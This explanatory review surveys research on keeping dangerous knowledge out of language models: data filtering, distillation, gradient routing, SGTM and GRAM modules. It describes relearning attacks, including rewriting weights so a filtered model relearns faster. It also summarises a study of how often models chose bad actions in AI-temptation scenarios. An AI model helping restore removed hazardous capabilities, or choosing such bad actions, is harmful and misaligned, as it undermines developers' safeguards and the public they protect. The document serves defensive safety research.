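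Filtering protects much less when the removed data are easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein sequence models, with up to 3 billion weights, on data without viral proteins. In the largest model, filtering lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 for viral proteins and had almost no effect for other proteins. Fine-tuning on viral proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, but at most about $80 in computing even for the largest. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective in these models but not durable.

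### Making the subject harder to learn

Two other teams used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They measured how much medical text a filtered model needs before it predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. In Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a model with 1.8 billion weights needed only 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after RMU. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering had a far larger advantage over circuit breaking.

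In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) asked whether a developer could do better by also training against the subject. They removed the most medical documents, which made up a fifth of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one.

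| Model size (weights) | Document filtering alone | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens. Suppression raised that limit twentyfold in the largest model, and its advantage grew with model size. Gradient ascent usually ruins a finished model, but it did little general damage here, perhaps because ordinary training continued between the ascent steps and maintained the model's other abilities. The model did get somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to the suppressed material among those Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep.

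The suppressed models learned medicine more slowly than models that had seen almost none of it, so they exceeded the standard for elimination. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether these models hold less medical knowledge or only organize it differently. The protection is still weak in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is 0.010% of what the model saw in pretraining.

The figures of 100,000 tokens here and 300 million in *Deep Ignorance* conflict less than they seem to. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their style and vocabulary, well before it can answer hard questions about their contents. The unfiltered models in the medical experiments were also small and probably knew little medicine, so matching them required less learning.

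### Does an absence of information slow an attacker down?

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes the *Deep Ignorance* result more directly. Deeb and Roger defined removal as zero mutual information between the weights and the answers. Rosati and colleagues show that a model that meets a condition of this kind may still learn the answers almost at once.

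Two models can be equally unable to do a task but differ in how well they resist being trained to do it. Suppose a model computes a × b × x, where x is always 1 or −1, and an attacker wants to train it to output x. If a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always 0, but one training step of the right size changes a to 1, and the model then always outputs x. If a = 0 and b = 0, the output is also always 0, but changing either weight alone leaves it at 0, so the gradient is zero and the model never learns.

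Rosati and colleagues then tested the published *Deep Ignorance* models. They rewrote the weights to change how fast each model learned without changing its outputs. After 293 training updates, the original unfiltered model answered 68.9% of its training questions correctly, and the original strictly filtered model 58.5%. The filtered model reached 69.3% when its weights were rewritten to speed up learning. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights to slow learning made it learn more slowly than the original filtered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to training once the form of the weights is taken into account.

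That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The experiment covered 293 updates and three runs, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained for up to 10,000 steps. On questions outside the training set, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model 60.0%. Some of the gap may therefore remain, although scores varied by several points between runs. But the experiment does show that an attacker may be able to rewrite the weights so that the model learns faster, and a relearning test should allow for this.

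### Copying only the wanted behaviour

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, and it requires someone to label the whole training set. Lee and colleagues looked for a method that could start from a model that already has the unwanted capability. They tried to remove Korean from small models that had learned English and Korean, and multiplication and division from small models that had learned all four arithmetic operations.

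Lee and colleagues took a model that had an unwanted skill and trained it to imitate an "oracle", a model never exposed to that skill. It matched the oracle almost perfectly, but it still relearned the skill quickly when fine-tuned on it. A second imitator, trained on the same oracle's outputs but starting from random weights, matched the oracle just as closely and learned the skill about as slowly as the oracle did. The first imitator had started with weights that supported the skill, and training it to copy the oracle's outputs created little pressure to remove that support.

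*Distillation* means training one network to reproduce another's outputs. Developers who want to remove a capability don't usually have a model that never learned it to copy, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They unlearned the capability with gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes predictions uniform, then distilled the result into a randomly initialized student. In every case the student resisted relearning better than its teacher, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. The unlearned teacher still contains the capability, but a student trained only on its outputs can't copy what those outputs don't show.

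However, the teacher has to be good. In arithmetic, RMU left its model with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the problems it should have forgotten. The uniform-prediction method left its model with 80% and 1.3% respectively, and the student trained from that model was much more resistant.

### Paying for part of the protection

Distilling into a fresh network costs about as much as training one. Lee and colleagues therefore developed *UNDO*, short for "Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs", which lets a developer pay less for less protection. It takes the unlearned model, damages a copy of it, and trains the copy to reproduce the undamaged model's outputs. The damage follows the formula

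θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + α β N

where θ_suppressed stands for the unlearned model's weights and N for random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network. α runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much of the old network to give up, while β scales the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = 1 and β = 1 the copy is a fresh network.

For example, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 2.0 and a noise value of 0.5 give a damaged weight of 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.83. Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the old weight, which fits the finding that α matters much more than β.

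The researchers scored resistance on a scale from ordinary unlearning to data filtering:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

P is each model's performance on the unwanted skill after a relearning attack. If the attack brings the unlearned model back to 80% accuracy, the filtered model to 20% and the UNDO model to 35%, robustness is (35 − 80) / (20 − 80), or 0.75. Damaging the model more made it more robust but required more training to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

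Evidence from a more realistic model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version to Gemma-2-2B, shrinking every weight by a quarter. This slowed relearning on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP but lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original training, so the researchers suspect that they stopped too early. Nobody has shown that the method matches filtering in a large model.

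For a company that has just finished training a large model, 60% of the cost of retraining it is still enormous. But developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Unlearning the capability in the large model before distilling it would add little to the cost, and might make the smaller model safe enough to release.

### What filters miss and what they throw away

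A filter is only as accurate as the labels it uses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French even though its developers had selected English documents, because some of those documents quoted a few words of French. A filter that keeps or removes whole documents either leaves such fragments in or discards much harmless text with them.

Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They replaced the medical words and phrases in otherwise ordinary documents with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict them. An ordinary model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computation to match the medical performance of their largest model trained this way. It needed about 1/30 to match the largest model trained with document filtering. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect in larger models. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering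 also reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did.

When the researchers deliberately flipped some labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold to remove more text, and a large enough model can relearn the harmless subjects from what remains. But the stricter filters also made the models worse at everything else. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, which would reverse the favourable trend.

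The useful text that a filter removes may matter most to people whom benchmarks don't represent. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examines sentences that common pretraining filters keep or discard. One filter flagged practical advice about a health condition, which an annotator wanted to keep because people with that condition would lose health information. Another annotator objected to a removal because the model would lose some political points of view. O'Brien and colleagues found no general decline in their models, but they caution that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks don't measure.

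### A model can use what it never learned

A filtered model can still understand a passage it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Filtering had removed facts from the models but left their ability to read and reason, which is also what makes them useful.

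Many models can now search the web, so a filtered model may be able to work with dangerous information if it is easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search without the model, so the model might add little. This argument is weaker for tasks where the information is easy to find but hard to interpret.

Circuit breaking did better than filtering when the prompt included the abstract. Models with circuit breaking often still failed to answer, because the method disrupts how a model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. The two methods so cover different weaknesses. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models on the subject and supplied the abstract, all the defences failed, including the combinations.

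The same limit could be useful for a model that stays on its developer's machines. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and give it access to that knowledge through a restricted database only when a trusted user needs it.

### Can filtering eliminate a tendency?

O'Brien and colleagues had to reconcile their success with less encouraging work on toxicity. Maini and colleagues had found that models trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training, and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* reported the same. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of Maini and colleagues' models and confirmed that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

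They hypothesize that the difference depends on what the filter is meant to prevent. In their explanation, scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't easily reconstruct it. A tendency such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything requires no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from almost any text about people.

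In 2026, Tice and colleagues ran a large test of a related question, whether models behave badly partly because they were trained on so much text about AI systems behaving badly. They trained 6.9-billion-weight models with and without text about AI. Removing that text meant replacing 9.3% of the pretraining data. For another model, they kept all the text and added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face serious temptations and act well. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. The table shows how often they chose the bad one.

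| Training data | Before safety training | Before safety training, scenarios with no matching documents | After safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The last column is for models that also had a standing instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. Without that instruction, the unfiltered and filtered models chose the bad action 35% and 31% of the time, respectively, so most of the benefit of filtering had disappeared. The effect of the good examples was much larger and lasted.

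These results support the distinction between knowledge and tendencies, with some reservations. Guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model may have had only a slight preference before safety training. The filtered model was also closer to chance on personality tests, and scored higher than the unfiltered one on traits such as manipulativeness. Tice and colleagues think it had learned little about how an AI system should behave. Removing bad examples had left it without a clear tendency, while adding good ones produced a better one. The scenarios were simple, though, and the researchers did only one training run for each kind of training data.

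Filtering can help more when a tendency comes from a few identifiable examples. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a method that predicts which fine-tuning examples will cause tendencies such as flattery and removes them before training. On a real chat dataset, filtering this way added less misalignment than any other method compared in three of four models and tied for the least in the fourth. When the researchers mixed in 10% flattering examples, the advantage grew, while discarding a random half of the data did not help. This filtering prevents fine-tuning from creating or strengthening a tendency, but it does not change what the model learned in pretraining.

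### Recognizing harm without knowing about it

A model that has never seen harmful material might also fail to recognize it. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2023 that filtering toxic text from training data made models less toxic but worse at identifying toxicity. Some researchers now argue for keeping such text in the training data, partly because of this finding.

Rathi and Radford checked whether the same problem arises with knowledge. They trained filtered models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. Token-filtered models refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

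Rathi and Radford suggest that a token-filtered model can recognize a question it should refuse just by noticing words it never learned to use. Toxicity is harder to spot because toxic remarks consist mostly of familiar words. As their explanation predicts, they found that filtered models were poor at telling one medical field from another, in this case neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse a whole subject, but probably not to answer only the safe questions within it.

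### Experts lose the capability too

Rathi and Radford's medical experiments suggest how a filtered model might answer legitimate questions. Their filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and one model, when asked about bone cysts, replied that they were "a type of bacteria". A patient might not notice such an error, so a filtered model also needs to learn when to decline to answer.

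For models that stay on the developer's machines, Rathi and Radford propose giving the public a filtered version and approved experts a complete one. The developer could make the complete version by continuing to train the filtered one on the removed text, rather than training from scratch. They expect this to be reasonably cheap for the developer but still expensive for an attacker. However, an attacker who obtained the weights and similar data could do the same training, so the attacker's main disadvantage would be the lack of data.

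The developer would also have to maintain a separate model for each set of user permissions, which a removable module would make unnecessary.

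## Is confining knowledge to a removable part of the model as good as never teaching it?

A removable virology module would let a developer serve both the public and a virology laboratory from one training run, but only if deleting it leaves a model much like one that never saw the virology text. Experiments on small models have come close to this, and removable modules have even done better than filtering when some of the training text lacked labels. But the largest model tested had 5 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models.

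### Choosing which weights learn from which text

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea behind these methods. In the forward pass of ordinary training, the network reads some text and predicts the next token. The backward pass then starts from the error in that prediction and works back through the network to calculate the gradient, which is how each weight should change.

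Gradient routing leaves the forward pass alone and puts masks on the backward one. For a component v whose output feeds into later components u, the calculation becomes

routed gradient at v = Σ α(v, u) × (routed gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v

The developer chooses α for each connection and each piece of text. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting an α to 0 stops the error signal from passing through that connection. The developer can therefore use the whole network to make predictions on a virology passage but train only a chosen part of it on that passage.

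In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights and routed a single token, "California", to the first coordinate of the residual stream in most of its layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which the researchers had routed. Adding a number to that coordinate made the model write about California. The researchers had chosen this direction before training, so they did not have to estimate thousands of coordinates to find it afterward.

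To remove a capability, they first *expanded* a network by adding spare neurons to some layers. They then *routed* the unwanted text so that it mainly changed the spare neurons during training. Finally, they *ablated* those neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on harmless text to repair the damage.

The researchers tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. They treated the fifth of the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands as unwanted. When every unwanted story was labeled, filtering them out before training was the most robust to retraining on 64 of them. Gradient routing did no better than RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles activations, once the researchers corrected for general damage to the model. So with perfect labels, this first version was clearly worse than never teaching the subject. When some labels were missing,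 gradient routing removed more of the unwanted knowledge than filtering did, both before and after retraining. But it also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text the researchers routed.

### Why unlabelled text ends up in the same place

It's odd that gradient routing can beat filtering when both use the same labels. Under both methods, the model still trains on any forest story the labels miss, and that story can change every weight.

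Cloud and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call *absorption*. Training on labelled text first creates useful features in the reserved neurons. When the model processes similar text without a label, those neurons are also active and already predict much of it. The remaining error is small, so training puts little pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same features.

As a toy model, suppose the output on a virology question is r + c, where r comes from the reserved weights and c from all the others, and the correct output is 1. Labelled text trains only r and raises it to 0.9. An unlabelled passage on the same point then produces an error of 0.1. If r and c share the correction equally, they end at 0.95 and 0.05, and deleting the reserved weights leaves an output of 0.05. If the labelled text were filtered out instead, there would be no reserved weights, and the same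 unlabelled passage could raise c to 1. The protection is weaker for unlabelled text that arrives before the reserved weights have specialized.

If this account is right, absorption should fail when the reserved weights are not used to process unlabelled text. DEMix, an older design, gives each subject its own module and runs only one module per layer at a time. An unlabelled forest story therefore goes to the module for ordinary stories, which learns it in full. In the children's story experiment, deleting DEMix's forest module removed no knowledge of forest stories unless every forest story had a label.

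Absorption also seems to work for tendencies. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent on a five-by-five grid to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. They could see which one it reached only in some episodes, and the agent could tell which squares they could observe. When trained on rewards alone, it learned to avoid observed ghosts but go to nearby unobserved ones. With gradient routing, observed episodes trained one module if the agent reached the diamond and another if it reached the ghost, while unobserved episodes trained the network as usual. When only the diamond module was run, the agent went to diamonds even on unobserved squares. With 5% of episodes observed, this method did about as well as the others did with six times as many observed episodes. The researchers caution that the remaining module must behave sensibly by itself, which is harder to arrange in a language model than on a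 small grid.

### A disputed virology result

The same team tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million weights by routing just 20 tokens, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved neurons raised the model's loss, its prediction error, by 1.69 on text about biological threats and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so at that point the deletion had damaged general ability more than virology.

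They next fine-tuned the model on web text for 32 steps to repair it, then retrained it on two virology documents for 20 steps. Loss ended 0.03 above its original level on web text and 0.18 above on virology. Leaving out the 20 routed tokens barely changed the virology figure, so the model had lost more than its knowledge of those tokens.

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that the comparison was unfair because the repair had used 32 different examples of web text, while the virology retraining had repeated the same two documents. The model might have regained less virology knowledge only because the researchers had tried less hard to restore it.

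The team accepted the criticism and ran a new test, retraining the damaged model on its original mixture of training text, which included some virology. They repeated the test 12 times with different samples. The loss on web text returned almost to its starting point, while the loss on virology stayed about 0.1 above its own. They argued that both would have recovered at about the same rate if the deletion had only done general damage. This is a reasonable answer to the objection, although the remaining gap is little more than half the original one. The test also doesn't show how quickly the model would relearn virology if someone trained it on a large collection of virology papers.

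Members of the team said they had also tried and failed to make the procedure work on finished models by fine-tuning. They suspected that once a representation is established in a model, it is too late to move it.

### Masking the weights themselves

Shilov and colleagues improved the method with *selective gradient masking*, or SGTM. The earlier version blocked gradients at activations, which distorted what the remaining weights learned. It also let unwanted text change some weights outside the reserved part. SGTM calculates all the gradients normally. For text labelled as unwanted, it then sets the gradients of the unreserved weights to zero just before the update. It switches the reserved weights off for text labelled as harmless and masks nothing for unlabelled text.

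The first experiments used models with up to 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In each layer of the largest model, the researchers reserved for Spanish 64 of the 2,048 neurons and one of the 32 *attention heads*, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of a text. They hid the labels on some of the Spanish stories to imitate a classifier that fails to catch them all. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM removed almost as much Spanish as a perfect filter. The SGTM model's English ended up about as good as a filtered model's four fifths of the way through training.

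They also measured how much of the unlabelled Spanish reached the weights that would remain. They trained ordinary models on all the English plus varying amounts of Spanish, and looked for the amount that gave the same loss on Spanish as the SGTM model had after deletion. *Leakage* is then

(Spanish tokens that teach an ordinary model the same amount) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens the SGTM model saw)

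When a fifth of the Spanish had no label, the SGTM model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000. Leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, since the model learns from whatever the filter misses just as it does from any other text.

In the 64-million-weight model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more. If that trend continues, it favours SGTM over filtering in large models. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If so, a filter would have to get more accurate with each generation. But the leakage trend covers only models of 8 to 64 million weights. English and Spanish also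 have largely different vocabularies, so they are probably much easier to separate than virology and cell biology.

The experiments also gave some direct evidence for absorption. Shilov and colleagues took a trained model, switched off all the masking and measured how strongly each kind of text would change each group of weights, relative to the size of those weights. Spanish mostly changed the reserved weights. But it changed the unreserved weights only slightly less than English did, which is hard to reconcile with leakage below 1%. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

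### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

A harder test used 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million weights. Wikipedia's classifier labeled the articles by topic, and biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. The researchers added no labeling errors, but plenty of biology appears in articles on medicine or chemistry. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

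The table gives each model's final performance as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means the model predicts a subject only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 38% less computation. A negative penalty means the model does better than the unfiltered model.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
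| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology and kept much more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, but it got slightly worse at general subjects. The filtered models got better at them because they used the time saved to train on other articles. Losing 5% of a training run matters little for a small model, but a company that spends a billion dollars on a run would in effect be giving up $50 million.

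The weak filter is a good alternative here because it removed nearly as much biology, hardly affected medicine and chemistry, and improved everything else. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that filtering looks practical on these figures. They argue that a much larger model could learn a dangerous subject from the few documents a filter misses, which experiments on a small model trained on Wikipedia can't show. Their case for SGTM therefore depends on how it works in larger models, where they haven't tested it.

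They also ran a relearning test, fine-tuning each model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. The RMU model needed 13 million tokens of biology and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. The strictly filtered model and the SGTM model both needed 92 million, so by this measure deleting the reserved weights was as good as never teaching the subject. For either of those two models, an attacker had to supply about two thirds as much biology as the original training data contained, which was about 137 million tokens from Wikipedia.

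SGTM had ended with slightly worse general knowledge than the filtered models, which might in itself have made it slower to relearn biology. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general knowledge as SGTM. SGTM now took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model, though it relearned faster at first before the two converged. The researchers infer that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially, but most of it more deeply.

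The results looked similar when the unwanted subject was military history and warfare. All the results measure how well a model predicts text, because the models were too small to score meaningfully on tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP. Shilov and colleagues also note that real dangerous material probably makes up less than 4% of a training set. They expect SGTM, like filtering, to be vulnerable when a user supplies the missing information in a prompt.

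### Several models from one training run

SGTM was mainly a way to produce one safe model. Roland and colleagues wanted a model that a developer could reconfigure for different users, and called their method *gradient-routed auxiliary modules*, or GRAM. Every layer keeps a large core block of neurons and gains a small extra block for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

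where E₁ is the core, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and each mᵢ is 1 if that block is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. With four modules there are 2⁴, or 16, possible settings.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make predictions together. Every batch of this text updates the module, but only a random share of the batches, half in the main experiment, also updates the core. A larger share makes the model better at virology but leaves more virology knowledge in the core. On general text, the researchers sometimes switch on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without one.

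A small test on children's stories compared GRAM with three alternatives. Filtering trained a separate model for each combination of topics. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, added a small adapter for each topic to a model trained without any of them. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, pushed a finished model's predictions towards uniform. Scores are *compute ratios*. A model scores 0.5 if it predicts as well as an ordinary model did halfway through training, and 1 if it matches the finished one.

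| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, presumably because a story about aliens uses mostly the same words as any other children's story. The important result is that GRAM came close to filtering in every column. LoRA's lower scores on removed topics are less impressive because it also did worse on general stories.

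The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million weights, 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. GRAM and LoRA both performed much like filtering. Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five settings the researchers compared, while GRAM needed only one.

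Deleting a LoRA adapter leaves a network that was never trained on the subject, because the developer trains the base model without that text and then freezes it. GRAM can't guarantee this, since its core learned from half of the virology batches, so LoRA is in principle closer to elimination. But GRAM performed as well on virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, while combining four LoRA adapters made performance worse on every subject. GRAM also handled missing labels far better.

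In that test, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as general text, so the models that were meant to lack the sensitive subjects learned them anyway and scored 0.85 on them. GRAM trained on unlabelled text with every module on and scored 0.60 once the modules were turned off. This is the best evidence so far that confining knowledge to a removable part can be better than trying never to teach it, when that attempt relies on imperfect labels.

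The labels were missing at random, however, whereas real classifiers tend to miss text that looks least like their training examples, such as a dangerous technique described in the vocabulary of an ordinary field. A module that has specialized in typical virology papers might not absorb such a passage. In their summary of the work, Roland and colleagues list such errors among the questions they want studied.

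### What happens as the models grow

Roland and colleagues also trained GRAM models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. With the module off, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on virology, and fine-tuning restored less of the lost ability. The researchers think small models improve on virology papers mostly by learning how English works, which general text also teaches. They think more of the improvement in larger models comes from learning virology itself, and a model without the module can't make that part of the improvement.

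These figures are relative, and Roland and colleagues point out that in absolute terms the bigger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A developer worried about a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to guide someone through a particular laboratory procedure, can't assume that a widening gap keeps a large model below that level.

The relearning test was also much gentler than the one for SGTM, using about half a million tokens per subject at every model size, compared with the 92 million it took to restore biology to the SGTM model. For the 800-million-weight model, half a million tokens was little more than 1% of the virology text in its training data. Because the amount stayed fixed while the training sets grew, part of the apparent gain in robustness at larger sizes comes from the attack shrinking relative to the training data. The comparison with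 filtering is still fair, since both methods faced the same attack, but a developer can learn little from it about what a well-supplied attacker would need.

No one knows yet whether the separation lasts through the rest of a model's training. Roland and colleagues stopped after pretraining, before the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They say fine-tuning could strengthen or weaken the separation. They also measured performance by prediction loss, so they did not show that a model with its cybersecurity module turned off fails at real hacking tasks.

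Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a plain account of the same research, calls the results preliminary. The company did the work with AE Studio, where most of the researchers are based. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

### Looking for the knowledge afterwards

A developer with a finished model might hope to avoid all this by finding where a capability already sits. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads on which particular skills depend. Llama-3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and testing them one at a time is slow. They instead switched off random groups of heads, measured the model's score each time, and modelled the scores as

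y = Φx + ε

Each row of Φ records which heads were switched off in one trial, y holds the scores, x holds each head's unknown effect, and ε is noise. If only a few heads matter, a regression that favours solutions with few non-zero effects can find them from far fewer trials than there are heads. About 100 trials were enough to find the heads that matter for mathematics.

Switching off the five heads that mattered most lowered Llama's score on school arithmetic problems by 41 points and its general scores by 1. Qwen2.5 7B's arithmetic score fell by 60 points. Switching off a different five heads in Llama reduced its swearing by 80 points.

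Bair and colleagues make clear that the mathematical heads are necessary for mathematics but not sufficient, so they are not a ready-made removable module. When they kept these heads and switched off most of the others, the model did poorly at mathematics. Earlier work had found that one of the two most important heads attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. A model that can't pick out the numbers will get the answer wrong even if everything else it needs for addition is intact elsewhere. Bair and colleagues were trying to locate skills rather than remove them permanently, and they did not test how quickly fine-tuning would bring them back.

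Hazardous knowledge was harder to localize. In the 8-billion-weight Llama, they found no set of heads with a large effect on WMDP scores. In two smaller Llama models, switching off a single head reduced WMDP scores to the level of guessing, but it did the same to scores on MMLU, the broad exam, while leaving other language tests unaffected. The head apparently helped the models answer multiple-choice questions about knowledge, dangerous or not. A developer who had checked only WMDP might have concluded that the dangerous knowledge was gone.

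Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, looked at the problem in models that control robots, where it is easy to see what else an edit breaks. They began with a model that could do ten simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer. For each task they also trained a specialist, and took the difference between its weights and those of the base model as a record of that skill. They then subtracted this difference from the model with all ten skills:

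θ_edited = θ_ten skills − α (θ_specialist − θ_base)

After subtraction at the standard strength, the model succeeded at the unwanted task no more than 15% of the time for five of the ten skills, while its average success on the other tasks stayed above 40%. The subtraction failed to remove three skills. In the remaining two cases, the model lost the target skill and all the others.

Even the five successful removals damaged other skills. When the researchers tuned α for each one and started the robot from new positions, the model never completed the unwanted task, but it kept on average only 52% of its success at the other nine. That figure ranged from 4% to 78%, and in four of the five cases the model entirely lost at least one skill it should have kept. Subtracting two skills at once left the remaining ones at 10%, and subtracting three or more left them at zero.

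For one skill, Wang and colleagues compared subtracting it with never teaching it. Subtraction left average success on the other nine tasks at 73.9%, compared with 95.6% for a model retrained without the skill. After brief fine-tuning, the model with the subtracted skill succeeded at it in 17 of 20 attempts, while a model that had never learned it still had no successes after the same training. They ran this relearning test only once, on one skill, but the difference is large, and they conclude that subtraction probably masks a skill rather than erasing it.

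The results fit what Cloud and colleagues say about deleting parts of finished language models, though robot skills and language-model knowledge may well behave differently. They cite work by Lo and colleagues, who found that models can very quickly relearn a concept after researchers cut out the neurons associated with it. Cloud and colleagues suggest that the exact weights behind a skill are too hard to identify after training. Training with reserved weights avoids the need to find them, because it makes the rest of the network learn to work without the reserved weights.

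### Deleting the module or guarding it

If a developer deletes a module before anyone else gets the weights, an attacker has to teach the model the subject again. In the Wikipedia experiment, this took about as much text as it did for a filtered model, so deletion came close to elimination. If the developer keeps the module for approved users, anyone who steals the weights can turn it on without any training. The protection is then only as good as the server security and user vetting, however carefully the developer isolated the knowledge.

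Access control of this kind is still stronger than refusal training against people who can only send prompts. A user who gets past a model's refusals can extract whatever it has learned, but little virology knowledge is left to extract when the model runs without its virology module. A developer could also run the public service from a copy without the modules and keep the complete model on fewer, better-guarded machines. This would be somewhat less convenient than serving everyone from one model, but would still need only one training run.

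Keeping a complete version under guard is also only worthwhile if that version is good at the subject. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model was already poor at biology before they deleted the reserved weights, with a compute penalty of 85%, because they had isolated the subject too strictly for the model to learn it properly. In a looser version, they reserved more neurons and let biology text change some of the shared weights. The penalty before deletion fell to 30%, which makes the complete model much more useful to a laboratory, but the penalty after deletion was 88%, compared with 95% for the weak filter. GRAM makes a similar compromise by letting its core learn from some of the sensitive text. A developer who intends to delete the module from every copy has no reason to accept this compromise and should isolate the subject as strictly as general performance allows.

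Deleting dangerous capabilities before release has become part of the debate over open-weight models. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on such models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". According to AE Studio, which has an interest in the matter, the statement also cites GRAM as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. Judd Rosenblatt of AE Studio, who worked on GRAM, has argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the United States should produce the leading open models, and that developers should remove dangerous capabilities before publishing the weights. Whether GRAM is suitable for this depends on how much training an attacker would need to restore those capabilities, which the researchers have so far tested only with half a million tokens per subject.

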